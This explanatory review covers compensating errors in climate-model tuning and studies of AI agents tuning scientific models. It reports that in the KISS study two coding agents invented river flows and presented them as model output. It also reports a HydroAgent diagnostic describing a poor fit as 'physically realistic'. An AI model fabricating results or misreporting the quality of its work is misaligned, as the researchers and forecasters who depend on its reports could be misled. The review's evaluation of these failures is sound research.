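Nam and colleagues compared 11 models, run with observed sea surface temperatures from June 2006 to December 2008, with three sets of satellite data. One satellite measured the height of clouds with a laser, another measured their brightness, and a set of instruments measured the energy leaving the Earth. A direct comparison would have been unfair because a satellite can miss low cloud under high cloud. So for eight of the models, the team used software that computes what the instruments would have measured over the simulated atmosphere.

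Low cloud covered about 30 per cent of the real tropics, and less than that in all but one of the models. High cloud covered about 34 per cent, and more than that in every model. Parts of the tropical ocean with almost no higher cloud make it possible to separate the brightness of low cloud from its amount. In those areas, the low clouds in every model reflected too much sunlight for a given amount of cloud. In some models, reflection also rose with cloud cover up to twice as fast as in reality.

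The cancellation was incomplete. Averaged over the tropics, all the models still overestimated both the sunlight that clouds reflect (about 46 watts per square metre in observations) and the heat that clouds trap (about 27 watts per square metre). These errors have opposite effects on the energy balance, so a model can have a reasonable balance even when both values are wrong.

Part of the excess brightness may come from how models calculate radiation. Many treat a cloud as a uniform slab, which makes it reflect up to 10 per cent more sunlight than a patchy cloud containing the same water. Most also stack neighbouring cloud layers directly on top of each other, and Nam and colleagues expected this to add about another 10 per cent. The Canadian model, which treated both most realistically, overestimated brightness the least.

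Nam and colleagues argued that overly bright low clouds probably exaggerate the cloud feedback, which is the change in the clouds' effect on the energy balance for each degree of warming. Low clouds can amplify or dampen warming, depending on the model, so the exaggeration would widen the disagreement between models without necessarily making them all too sensitive. The argument relies on earlier work suggesting that the radiative effect of low clouds, their extent and the humidity of the air around them reinforce one another. It is plausible, but Nam and colleagues did not measure how much correcting a model's clouds would change its projected warming.

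In 2022, Konsta and colleagues reported that low clouds over tropical oceans were still too few and too bright in six newer models, and that they were also too compact and too uniform.

### A radiation scheme that needed extra cloud

If radiation calculations are partly to blame, tuning could be compensating for their errors by introducing errors in the simulated clouds. Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque tested this by introducing a known error and examining how it affected the tuning. They describe the test in *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, a manuscript submitted to the *Journal of Advances in Modeling Earth Systems*.

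Most climate models ignore the sides of clouds, because they calculate sunlight as if it travelled only up and down within each column of air. Real cumulus clouds reflect less than this calculation predicts when the sun is overhead, because some light escapes through their sides, and more when the sun is low, because their sides catch extra light. A model without these three-dimensional effects therefore makes cumulus clouds too bright under a high sun and too dim under a low one, by around 10 watts per square metre in each case. The two errors cancel when the sun is about 40 to 50 degrees from overhead.

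The researchers used history matching to tune 13 cloud and convection parameters in a single-column version of the French atmosphere model LMDZ. They did this twice, once with a radiation scheme that included three-dimensional effects and once with a scheme that left them out. The targets were the sunlight reflected by four cloud scenes, two over land and two over a tropical ocean, with the sun overhead, 44 degrees from overhead and 77 degrees from overhead. The reference values came from simulations with cells 25 metres wide and a detailed calculation of how light scatters through the simulated clouds. The researchers therefore knew the true amount of cloud, but they did not use it as a target.

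Both schemes also need settings that describe the shape of clouds, such as how much the layers overlap and how unevenly water is spread within them. The researchers tried several choices for these settings, each fixed in advance. The table shows the errors of the best run in each experiment. Cloud fraction in the table means the fraction in the cloudiest layer.

| 3D effects | Cloud-shape settings | Target | Mean error in reflected sunlight (W/m²) | Mean error in cloud fraction |
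|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Best for the 3D scheme | Three sun angles | 2.5 | 0.016 |
| No | Best for the 3D scheme | Three sun angles | 8.3 | 0.094 |
| No | Best for the scheme without 3D | Three sun angles | 7.4 | 0.072 |
| Yes | Compromise | Three sun angles | 2.8 | 0.044 |
| No | Compromise | Three sun angles | 8.3 | 0.084 |
| Yes | Compromise | Average over angles | 0.3 | 0.037 |
| No | Compromise | Average over angles | 0.8 | 0.048 |

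Tuning to sunlight alone also produced about the right amount of cloud with three-dimensional effects, but far too much without them. The true cloud fractions in the four scenes ranged from 0.03 to 0.11 and averaged 0.064, so a mean error of 0.094 is larger than the average cloud fraction.

The errors at separate sun angles show how this happened. In one scene, the simpler scheme reflected 20.5 watts per square metre too little under the low sun, even when the researchers gave it the correct clouds. Adding cloud reduced that shortfall to about 15, but it also increased reflection under the overhead sun, where the scheme was already too bright, until the excess there was about 15 too. More cloud would then have made the worst error larger, so the tuning stopped. The manuscript's abstract describes the resulting fluxes as reasonable, which seems generous, since the mean error was still more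 than three times that of the fuller scheme.

The missing effects and unsuitable cloud-shape settings both contributed to the extra cloud. The first comparison used settings chosen for the three-dimensional scheme, which make clouds too dim when the effects are switched off. Settings chosen for the simpler scheme reduced its cloud error from 0.094 to 0.072, which is still large.

When the researchers targeted the average over eight sun angles instead, most of the difference between the schemes disappeared. In the best runs, the gap in mean cloud error fell from 0.040 to 0.011, although according to the abstract the change removed the mechanism "entirely". The radiation scheme itself was no better. Its error under a low sun grew because the target no longer constrained it, but the error stopped distorting the clouds.

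This limits what the result implies for existing climate models, whose developers usually tune to annual global averages. These averages include many sun angles, so most of the error should cancel before it affects the tuning. Coulon-Decorzens later found that including three-dimensional effects did not significantly change global radiation in a full simulation, although it helped avoid compensation between individual processes. The extra cloud is more likely to appear if a team tunes to observations from high latitudes, where the sun is usually low. The experiments did not simulate warming, so they provide no estimate of the effect on projections.

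When the researchers gave the three-dimensional scheme perfect clouds and tuned only its shape settings, the best fits implied clouds that were too compact, with too little total cover. They first describe this as getting the right reflectivity for the wrong reasons, but they are less sure in their discussion, where they suggest that the settings may be meaningful only within the scheme. If so, the settings need not match the geometry of real clouds. The same doubt applies to any tuned parameter that has no measurable counterpart.

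Climate models can also get the timing of clouds wrong. *Hidden Warming Effects of Cloud Cycle Errors in Climate Models* (2017) compared the daily cycle of cloud in climate models with satellite data and with reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather. The models' average cloud cover was fairly good, but over land it varied too little during the day and peaked too early. A simple radiation calculation indicated that these errors made the land absorb too much energy. The paper proposes that calibration to observed temperature offset the excess by putting too much liquid water in the clouds, which makes them more reflective. The evidence is that cloud water was positively correlated with the temperature the paper used as its reference. This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody retuned a model with the timing corrected. The effect on projections is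 unknown here too.

### Aerosol cooling against climate sensitivity

Errors in present-day clouds matter for projections only if they also change how a model responds to greenhouse gases or pollution. In 2007, Kiehl reported a compensation that directly involves those responses. Models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have weaker forcing, so the models reproduced twentieth-century warming fairly well despite very different sensitivities. Most of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose cooling effect varied by a factor of three between models.

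Kiehl compared existing models without retuning them. If the relation came from compensating errors, the models' good match to past warming was weak evidence about future warming.

The relation was much weaker in the next generation of models, CMIP5. In 2013, Forster and colleagues found no significant link between these models' sensitivity and their total forcing in 2003. Some models had a large positive forcing and warmed more than the real world did. Forster and colleagues saw no sign that modelling groups had adjusted their aerosols to reproduce the observed trend.

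That finding weakens the case that modelers generally tune aerosols to offset sensitivity, but there is still evidence for a form of the relation. Song and colleagues cite several studies, most recently one by Wang and colleagues in 2021, in which models with stronger aerosol cooling through clouds also had clouds that amplified warming more. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Forster and colleagues, who compared total forcing with overall sensitivity. Both of those quantities include other effects that can hide a relation between their cloud components. Wang and colleagues suggested that tuning may have produced the pattern, because modelers may have adjusted parameters directly or changed a model's physics when its sensitivity looked unrealistic. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Song and colleagues found the same pattern in model versions that nobody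 had tuned to past warming.

To test how such a relation affects projections, Song and colleagues used a very simple climate model that calculates only global averages. They drew three sets of 1,000 pairs of values, each pair combining an aerosol forcing through clouds with a cloud feedback, and ran the model with every pair. In one set, strong aerosol cooling tended to go with cloud feedbacks that strongly amplify warming. In another, it tended to go with feedbacks that amplify warming weakly, and in the third the two were unrelated. They then kept the runs that warmed by 0.95 to 1.20 °C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, as the real world did.

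In the set where the two effects tended to offset each other, 42 per cent of the runs passed this test, compared with 28 per cent where they were unrelated and 24 per cent where they tended to reinforce each other. Before the test, the offsetting set's range of warming for 2100 was 29 per cent narrower than the reinforcing set's. After the test, it was the widest of the three, because past warming ruled out fewer of the offsetting set's runs. The study imposed these relations (correlations of −0.6, 0 and 0.6), so the percentages are illustrative and are not estimates for real climate models.

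### Three versions of one model

A pattern across models can't show how tuning affected any one of them. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy addressed this in 2013 by tuning a single model, GFDL's CM3, to the same radiation balance in three ways. They varied the size that cloud droplets must reach before the model turns them into rain, then adjusted other cloud parameters to restore the balance. The three versions had almost indistinguishable present-day climates.

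| Version | Droplet radius at which rain starts (micrometres) | Cooling by aerosols through clouds | Twentieth-century warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | Weakest | Close to observed |
| CM3 (the released model) | 8.2 | Intermediate | Less than observed |
| CM3c | 10.6 | Strongest | Almost none |

Pollution gives clouds more droplets, but smaller ones. If droplets must grow large before they rain out, smaller droplets delay the rain, so the clouds hold more water and reflect more sunlight. If rain starts at a small droplet size, pollution delays it less. The aerosol effect therefore differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre between the versions. Dividing this by about 2 watts per square metre per degree, the average for climate models in the approximation by Hourdin and colleagues, gives a difference of 0.6 °C in past warming, which is most of the warming in the twentieth century.

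The experiment shows that a radiation target can leave the aerosol effect almost unconstrained, but it doesn't by itself show which version is wrong. CM3w, which uses the small droplet threshold, best matches the warming record. But when Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens checked the rain process against satellite observations, also in 2013, the small threshold reproduced the observed formation of rain worst and the large threshold reproduced it best. So a version of CM3 that warms correctly does so with rain that starts too easily, and something else in the model must be offsetting that error. The two tests don't identify this second error, which could be an aerosol effect that is too strong for a different reason, or a response to greenhouse gases that is too weak.

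For projections, the most important difference between the versions is how much warming aerosols currently offset. If all three respond equally to greenhouse gases and aerosol pollution then disappears, the same rough arithmetic implies that CM3c would warm by up to about 0.6 °C more than CM3w from the loss of aerosols. The two would end up at similar temperatures, but CM3c would warm much more from today to get there.

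*Towards Resolving Equifinality in Aerosol-Cloud Radiative Forcing Through Process-Level Constraints* (Stanford, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2026) isolates the same problem in a simpler setting. It describes a twin experiment with version 3 of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, in which only two numbers were varied. One scales the rate at which cloud droplets merge to form the first drizzle, and the other scales the rate at which drizzle drops collect more droplets. The target was to match the sunlight and heat leaving the planet in the standard version of the model, each to within about 2 watts per square metre.

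Two groups of solutions remained. One had an aerosol forcing through clouds of about −0.78 watts per square metre, in line with the standard version. The other group's radiation fitted too, but its forcing was about −0.95. There, drizzle formed too easily but grew too slowly, so rain was frequent and light. The clouds contained less water than the standard version's, which would normally mean less cooling. But in the cleaner air of 1850 they were fragile, and adding pollution thickened them a great deal. The researchers could see this only by also running the model with pre-industrial aerosols, because the present-day radiation showed no sign of it.

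Adding the amount of water in the clouds as a target eliminated the false group when the measurement was accurate to 20 per cent, which is realistic for satellites, but not when it was accurate only to 50 per cent. The difference in forcing, 0.17 watts per square metre, is much smaller than in CM3 and would change past warming by less than 0.1 °C. However, it comes from only two parameters in a model with no structural error to compensate for, whereas real tuning involves more parameters and models that do have structural errors.

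### The recalibration of E3SM version 1

E3SM's first version, released in 2018, had a climate sensitivity of 5.3 °C, high compared with estimates from other evidence, and a strong aerosol effect. The high sensitivity increases simulated past warming and the aerosol effect reduces it, but the two did not cancel at every stage of the record, and the full model's temperature history differed noticeably from the observed one. In *Better calibration of cloud parameterizations and subgrid effects*, Ma, Harrop and colleagues (2022) looked for causes in how E3SM's developers had tuned the model's atmosphere.

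The original tuning aimed to match observed climate averages and satisfy the energy balance. One of the compensating errors behind this match involved high ice clouds in the tropics. The developers set the rate at which storm clouds turn water into rain to 0.007, more than three times the usual 0.002. The storms rained out most of their water, leaving little to form ice cloud higher up. The tuning compensated by letting more of the smallest sulphate particles seed ice crystals. This produced many tiny crystals that fell slowly, so the ice clouds held little water but lasted a long time and reflected a lot of sunlight.

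Ma and colleagues found such problems by working through the physical processes in one type of cloud at a time. They returned the rain rate to 0.002, made it harder for small particles to seed ice, and then adjusted other parameters by hand, one by one. They focused on clouds rather than trying to improve every standard score. The simulated clouds and rainfall improved substantially, as did other parts of the climate they had not targeted.

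Ma and colleagues did more than recalibrate the model. They also added a missing process, the extra evaporation caused by gusts of wind around storms, and let local temperature variations affect where storms form. By Schmidt and colleagues' definition, this is model development as well as tuning. Some of the improvement may have come from the new physics, which also introduced new tunable numbers, including a factor of 2 that strengthens the effect of the temperature variations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might produce an equally accurate present-day climate.

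After the changes, clouds, rainfall and surface temperature all unexpectedly reacted less to aerosols, even though the global average forcing from aerosols and the total forcing from human activity stayed the same. Ma and colleagues conclude that knowing the global average forcing precisely is not enough to constrain past or future climate change, because it also matters where the forcing occurs and whether it acts on sunlight or on heat. A check such as the one in *ClimateBench v2.0*, which accepts or rejects a model by its global aerosol forcing, would have given both versions the same result.

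The cloud feedback also weakened, which suggests that the full model's sensitivity would be below 5.3 °C. Ma and colleagues could not say how far below because they had not yet connected the recalibrated atmosphere to an ocean, and they expected that the connected model might need retuning. Still, this is firmer evidence about projections than in the two cloud cases, because the team ran both versions of the atmosphere in a warmer climate and measured how the response changed.

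### A disputed case: MPI-ESM1.2

The Max Planck team lowered the climate sensitivity of MPI-ESM1.2 from about 7 °C in a development version to about 2.8 °C, to match twentieth-century warming. In the other cases, someone has at least partly identified the errors, but here it is disputed whether there is a compensating error at all. If the low clouds in the development version dissipated too quickly as the climate warmed, slowing their dissipation may simply have corrected a mistake. But if the model's aerosol forcing or its ocean was wrong, the lower sensitivity may be hiding that error.

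Mauritsen and Roeckner defend their tuning by arguing that every modeller knows how much the world has warmed, so a model's agreement with the record is never a purely empirical result, even if its developers did not formally tune to it. Their previous model had warmed too much, which gave them a specific reason to tune. They changed sensitivity through cloud processes that other researchers had already proposed as important, in particular shallow clouds in the trade winds and clouds of mixed ice and water at high latitudes. They also published what they did, so readers can see that the match is not a successful prediction.

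Later evidence offers some support for the value they chose. A 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from cloud processes, the historical record and ancient climates, and gave a likely sensitivity range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. A value of 2.8 °C falls within that range, while 7 °C is far above it. The support is only partly independent because the assessment also used historical warming. Even if the model's total sensitivity is correct, its individual cloud feedbacks could still contain errors that offset each other.

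One objection to tuning a model's sensitivity to match past warming is that the match can't show whether sensitivity was the right thing to change. The approximation ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ) illustrates the problem, where F is the forcing, κ is the ocean's heat uptake and λ is the climate feedback, equal to −3.7 divided by the sensitivity if doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre. If κ is 0.8 and the total forcing is 1.7, a model with a sensitivity of 7 °C warms by 1.28 °C and one with a sensitivity of 2.8 °C warms by 0.80 °C. But the more sensitive model would also warm by 0.80 °C if its aerosols cooled the planet by an extra 0.64 watts per square metre, which is well within the uncertainty about aerosols. If the forcing later rises to 4.0 with no aerosols left, the more sensitive model warms by 3.0 °C and the other by only 1.9 °C.

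So the team could have matched the record in two ways with very different consequences for the future, and could not have determined from the record which was right. They had other reasons for preferring to change the clouds, and those reasons, not the improved match, are the evidence that the lower sensitivity is realistic. The match also no longer counts as a test of the model. The Max Planck team was unusual but not alone in tuning this way. In the 2014 poll by Hourdin and colleagues, 21 per cent of centres said that they adjusted parameters using simulations of the twentieth century.

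Nobody has shown that MPI-ESM1.2 reproduces past warming through two wrong responses that offset each other. Ruling this out would require evidence the team did not use in tuning, such as observations of how clouds respond to warming or reconstructions of the climate of the last ice age. Researchers have used the ice-age climate to test NCAR's CESM2.

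## What AI agents have done when tuning models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to describe an AI agent tuning a full climate model. *legoESM* (2026) presents a climate model that researchers built with AI agents, and Lamb's agents wrote rain formulas that ran outside any climate model. Agents have tuned models of galaxies, rivers, cancer, turbulence and power equipment, which are smaller or take less compute to run. In several of these experiments, the agents beat conventional optimizers while running few simulations.

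To detect compensating errors, researchers need information besides the target, such as known true parameters (as in a twin experiment), separate data on the model's parts, or outside knowledge of which values are plausible. The studies of galaxies, turbulence and cancer each had one of these, and all three found wrong or implausible parameters despite good fits. The river studies had none, so they could not have detected such errors. Lamb had suitable data but scored the formulas on their combined output.

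### Cosmology: the right curve from the wrong parameters

Tirapongprasert and Ho tested AgenticTuner in 20 twin experiments, each with different true values for the 12 parameters. Five describe the universe as a whole and include the amount of matter and σ8, which measures how clumpy the matter is. The other seven control the winds that blow gas out of galaxies, the growth of black holes and the energy black holes release. These processes weaken clustering on small scales.

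Before each full simulation, which could take hours, a fresh copy of the language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the notebook and the results of earlier trials. It could also consult the written guide, the source code and the quick approximation. The approximation took seconds but covered only the five cosmological parameters, because it left out winds and black holes. The model had to write down its reasoning for the next trial before seeing the outcome, so that it could not present a later explanation as a prediction.

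The score is the average squared mismatch, relative to the noise:

χ² per bin = (1/n) Σ (P_sim − P_target)² / σ²

P is the strength of clustering in each of n ranges of scale, and σ is the noise that comes from measuring a limited volume of space. The search succeeds when the score falls below 1. The agent needed a median of 8.5 full simulations (68 per cent interval 6.0 to 14.1), and Bayesian optimization needed 17.5 (14.4 to 24.2).

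The comparison favours the agent because it had a guide, source code and a quick approximation, while the Bayesian optimizer had none of these and began with five random trials. Tirapongprasert and Ho attribute part of the agent's advantage to this extra information. They have not yet tested which piece of it matters, or how the agent compares with a human scientist.

In some successful runs, parameters ended further from their true values than they started. In one such run the agent adjusted the winds, and in another it reached the target by adjusting σ8 early on. Tirapongprasert and Ho attribute this to the clustering curve rather than to a limitation of the agent, because different combinations of parameters produce the same curve.

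The reply is right about the cause, since no search method can recover information that the target does not contain. But the tuned simulation still has compensating errors, because its parameters are wrong in ways that offset each other. It could give wrong results for anything that depends on those parameters separately, such as how much gas the winds remove from galaxies. Tirapongprasert and Ho show parameter errors for two representative runs and do not say how often the problem occurred.

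Tirapongprasert and Ho anticipated part of this problem. They warned the agent in its instructions that a σ8 below its true value "can fake" much of the effect of winds and black holes in the quick approximation, and that full simulations are therefore the only real check. But the runs that ended with worse parameters had passed that check too. The researchers plan to add other observables, which could help if those respond differently to winds and σ8.

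### Turbulence: a better score from a worse equation

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD*, let an agent change the equations as well as the parameters. In their simplest test, the agent had to work out how a simulated two-dimensional flow loses energy. The researchers had generated the target with a damping law that they hid from it:

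D(k) = α + ν k⁴

D is the rate at which motion dies away, and k is larger for smaller eddies. The first term is a drag that acts equally on eddies of all sizes, while the second acts mainly on the smallest. The agent started with half the true drag and no second term. It tried to match the energy spectrum, which is the amount of energy in eddies of each size.

The agent was built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of 30 experiments, it proposed a law and wrote the code for it. It could then use the flow solver to calculate how the error would change with each coefficient, and use the results to train the coefficients.

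| Damping law | α | ν (× 10⁻⁷) | Error in the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True law | 0.15 | 5.0 | – |
| Starting model | 0.075 | none | 41.4 |
| Second term added, drag unchanged | 0.075 | 5.2 | 4.06 |
| Both terms trained | 0.138 | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Both terms plus an eddy viscosity | not given | further from 5.0 | 0.34 |

The agent found the correct form of the law, with coefficients 8 and 10 per cent too low. In the last experiment of that run, it then added an eddy viscosity, a standard damping term that the true law does not contain. The error fell by more than half, but the coefficient ν moved further from its true value. This is a compensating error, because an unnecessary term and a wrong coefficient together matched the target better than the correct form had. The two low coefficients probably left the flow with too little damping, and the extra term supplied more.

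The flow is chaotic, so the same law scores differently each time it runs, and part of the improvement may be chance. The system would have built on the new law anyway, because it uses whichever law has the lowest error as the base for the next experiment. Liu and colleagues could see the problem only because they knew the true law; without it, the last version would have looked like the best one.

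### Cancer: a close fit with implausible values

Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) gave their language model much less freedom in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*. It only proposed parameter values, and a separate program checked them, ran the simulation and returned the results. "Grey-box" means that anyone can read the simulation's code, although the combined effect of its parameters is hard to predict.

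The simulation follows HIV-positive men who have sex with men as they develop precancerous lesions and, in some cases, anal cancer. The researchers use it to judge whether screening is worth its cost. Ten parameters, one for each five-year age group from 30 to 79, set the yearly probability that a lesion heals. The targets were the rates of new cancers in the eight age groups from 40 to 79. With ten parameters and eight targets, at least two dimensions of the parameter space are unconstrained.

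The agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6 27B, ran 16 simulations per attempt. A Bayesian optimizer called BAxUS ran 110, and the older Nelder–Mead algorithm averaged 486. Over ten attempts, the agent's median error was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS. The agent took four to seven times as long, because the language model was slower than the simulation.

The fits were very close, but the healing probabilities behind them jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues call this pattern incoherent, and their remark appears to apply to the conventional optimizers too. They then repeated the tuning, requiring that the probability never rise with age. The table shows the final values in one logged run of each kind.

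| Age group | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 0.280 | 0.307 |
| 35–39 | 0.280 | 0.306 |
| 40–44 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| 45–49 | 0.321 | 0.302 |
| 50–54 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
| 55–59 | 0.310 | 0.302 |
| 60–64 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| 65–69 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 70–74 | 0.302 | 0.299 |
| 75–79 | 0.299 | 0.298 |

Anyone choosing by error alone would pick the version without the rule, even though it is implausible. That version matched the cancer rate in every age group to within about 0.5 per cent. With the rule, the model's rate for the youngest group was 4.7 per cent too low, and the overall error was 29 times larger.

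The study does not establish whether the jumps compensate for an error in the model's structure or fit noise in the cancer data. The rule excludes one kind of implausible answer and leaves a visible mismatch that someone can investigate, but it does not prove that the smoother values are right.

Before tuning began, the language model had summarized the simulation's code and noted that healing rates would generally need to decline with age, which could have helped the agent avoid the problem. But in the run without the rule, its second guess made the rates rise with age, from 0.28 to 0.33. In its published reasoning for the last step, the model discussed which age groups were too high or too low but did not mention the uneven pattern.

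Gómez-Guillén and colleagues argue that such written reasoning makes the search auditable and could help an analyst spot an implausible result. In this log, though, each step sounds sensible, and the problem is visible only in the parameter values. In the constrained runs, the separate program rejected any proposal that broke the rule, so the result did not depend on the agent's judgement.

### River flow: nine language models and an expert

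Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HydroAgent*, tested agents on CREST, a river model that US National Weather Service forecasters use for flash-flood warnings. The agents tuned it to the measured flow at four gauges, whose river basins ranged from 329 to 40,792 square kilometres. They could adjust eleven parameters, such as how much water the soil holds and how water moves along channels. The main score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

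NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_obs − Q_sim)² / Σ(Q_obs − average Q_obs)²

Q is the flow in each hour. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. Under the hydrological rubric that the researchers adopted, scores up to 0.50 are unsatisfactory. An experienced hydrologist reached 0.85 using a statistical sampling program.

Nine language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had up to 20 rounds per gauge, with up to ten simulations per round. At the main gauge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Three others scored between 0.61 and 0.67, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.25, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored below zero.

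The paper is inconsistent about the other gauges. It says Opus 4.7 matched the expert in the largest basin, but an appendix says no model scored above 0.70 there. The abstract also presents scores from the main gauge as averages over all four gauges.

Li and colleagues describe three recurring failures:

- **Stopping early.** Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 stopped after one round and GPT-5.4 Pro after two, although the fit could clearly have improved.
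- **Impossible values.** Weaker models repeatedly proposed values outside the allowed ranges, such as a negative share of paved ground.
- **The wrong remedy.** Models often correctly noticed that the river fell too quickly or too slowly after a flood, but then adjusted the flow in channels instead of the soil and drainage parameters that control the fall. Even the best models did this.

The third failure could easily create a compensating error. If changing the wrong parameter happens to improve the score, the agent has a reason to keep the change, and the original fault stays in the model. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

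### What HydroAgent's reward leaves out

The researchers then trained a small open language model, Qwen3-4B, to tune the river model. They first had it imitate records of GPT-5 doing the task. It learned the format of the work but stopped experimenting, and at three of the four gauges it ran only one simulation. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model practises the task and training strengthens whatever earns a higher reward. They call the result HydroAgent.

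Along the way, the model earned 0.02 for each valid choice of parameters, 0.05 for each valid simulation and an amount equal to any gain in its best NSE. A malformed command cost 0.5. At the end of each attempt, it received:

final reward = best NSE (limited to between −1 and 1)
+ 0.5 if the best NSE exceeds the target for that gauge
+ 0.02 × number of evaluations
+ 0.10 × number of improvements after the first
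− 1 if it never produced a valid evaluation

Suppose the model makes 12 evaluations, five of which improve on its previous best, and ends at 0.68 without reaching the target. Its final reward is 1.32, which is 0.68 plus bonuses of 0.24 for the evaluations and 0.40 for the improvements. If it had reached 0.68 on its first evaluation and stopped, it would have received only 0.70. The researchers added these bonuses to teach the model to keep trying.

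NSE was the only measure of fit in the reward. The model also had access to the errors in peak flow, timing and total volume, but reducing them did not increase its reward unless NSE also rose.

| Basin area (km²) | NSE before training | After imitation only | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 2,033 | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3,209 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 40,792 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |

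Full training raised NSE at every gauge, although it remained well below the expert's 0.85. At the main gauge, in the smallest basin, NSE rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, while the error in peak flow worsened by 163 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that correcting the volume of water after the flood changed how the model distributed flow among the peaks. Peak error improved at the other three gauges, but the worse result at the main gauge matters because a model for flash-flood warnings has to get the peaks right.

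This shows that a model can score well on NSE even when it has become less accurate in the part of the output that matters most. That loss of accuracy is not in itself a compensating error, because NSE squares the error in each hour, so a shortfall in one hour cannot cancel an excess in another.

Written diagnoses can be misleading too. The paper gives an example of its diagnostic tool's output for a simulation with an NSE of 0.22, an unsatisfactory fit by the researchers' own rubric. The simulated peak was 40 per cent too low and 32 hours off, but the output describes the simulation as well calibrated, the timing error as minimal and the performance as "consistent and physically realistic".

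The study could not have detected compensating errors, because it had no known true parameters and did not compare the model with measured soil moisture or groundwater. The NSE also appears to come from the same two months of flow that the agents tuned to. Li and colleagues warn that wrong parameters could reach operational forecasts and cause false flood warnings or suppress real ones. They recommend keeping a hydrologist involved.

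The language models in the benchmark date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may tune better. *TuneBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, had agents tune models of a generator's controls and a battery storage system. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 reproduced every target response accurately within 15 simulations. They also beat random search and a genetic algorithm, with errors up to a hundred times smaller. These results measure how closely the responses match the targets, so they do not show whether the parameters are right.

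### Running a river model without tuning it

In *KISS*, a different team (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could run a river model at all. Ten coding agents had to prepare the inputs for a model called VIC, run it with default parameters, route the water downstream and compare the result with measured flow. Each agent made 100 attempts in each of three Chinese river basins, for a total of 3,000 attempts across all ten agents. The agents had a package of ready-made tools, step-by-step checks and troubleshooting advice.

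With this package, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each completed 84 per cent of their attempts, and the weakest agent completed 33 per cent. The stated pass mark was an NSE of only 0.2, but it is unclear whether this mark was used, because in their methods section the researchers require only a valid score. They also report an NSE of 0.148 for one basin under the default parameters, so a faithful run there would fail a mark of 0.2.

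Six of the agents also made ten attempts each without the package, and none succeeded more than four times. Two of them, Kimi Coding and Qwen3 Coder+, invented river flows and presented them as output from the model. This is a more basic problem than a compensating error because the model had not produced the flows, so anyone checking an agent's tuning must first confirm that the simulations ran.

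Li, Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to other scientific models. They compared the reported results with log files to confirm that each model had run and that the scores were correct. They did not re-examine the agents' decisions, so a poor choice that led to a good score would have passed this check.

In one demonstration, an agent used three models to check a claim that a farming cooperative had cut its nitrous oxide emissions by 30 per cent. The models disagreed by 55 percentage points. The agent found two configuration errors, calibrated the parameters to the local soil and suggested that the actual reduction was 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and leave systematic assessment to later work.

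### Agents that write rain formulas

Lamb's study is the closest of these to climate modelling. Each of ten language models produced ten candidate formulas and revised them over four rounds, using feedback from training simulations. Lamb then scored the candidates on the same 100 test simulations as the published formulas.

Of the 100 candidates, 19 predicted the mass of rain more accurately than Seifert–Beheng, the best of the four published formulas in the study. Seven of the 19 came from Claude Opus 5.5. After Lamb refitted Seifert–Beheng to the same reference simulations, only two candidates still beat it, both from Opus 5.5. The better one had a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the refitted formula and 0.26 for the published version. But that candidate's average percentage error for rain mass was slightly worse than the refitted formula's, at 48 per cent compared with 47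 per cent.

The best candidate modifies the Seifert–Beheng formula in several ways at once. It changes how existing rain affects the formation of new drizzle, and makes the rate at which raindrops collect cloud droplets depend on droplet size. It also removes a fifth fewer cloud droplets for each gram of cloud water the rain collects. Each change could be an improvement, or some could offset errors in the others.

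Lamb's data could help settle this, because the reference simulations record drizzle formation and droplet collection separately. But the published scores compare only the resulting amounts of cloud and rain and the time rain forms. The 100 test simulations also use the same ranges of water content and droplet size as the training simulations, so errors that cancel in training could cancel in the tests too.

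Ordinary refitting can also leave it unclear whether a change corrects a formula or compensates for another flaw in it, as when Lamb refitted Seifert–Beheng. The constant that sets the basic rate of drizzle formation fell to 18 per cent of its published value, and another constant, which strengthens drizzle formation once some rain exists, rose 42-fold. These changes partly offset each other.

A separate experiment shows that some automatic checks reveal little about the physics. Lamb gave the language models published papers and asked them to turn the formulas into code. For one formula, she supplied only the first two parts of a series whose rate equations appear in the fourth. Even so, 74 of 100 attempts produced code that ran, conserved mass and remained stable. Those checks could not show whether the models knew the equations from training or had worked out their own.

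All the formulas ran in a box model, which simulates droplets colliding but leaves out the winds and temperature changes of a real cloud. Lamb warns that success at this scale "does not guarantee good performance after coupling" to a full model. Interactions with other processes could amplify small errors or change which formula performs best. The best candidate leads the refitted formula by so little that these interactions could easily reverse their order.

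## Whether agents add to the risk

The tuning studies show that an agent can reach a good fit with wrong parameters, but not that agents do so more often than experts or numerical optimizers. No published study appears to have counted compensating errors for all three on the same task. The case that agents add to the risk therefore depends partly on reasoning and partly on how agents behave in other work, mostly statistics and programming.

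### Three routes to a misleading fit

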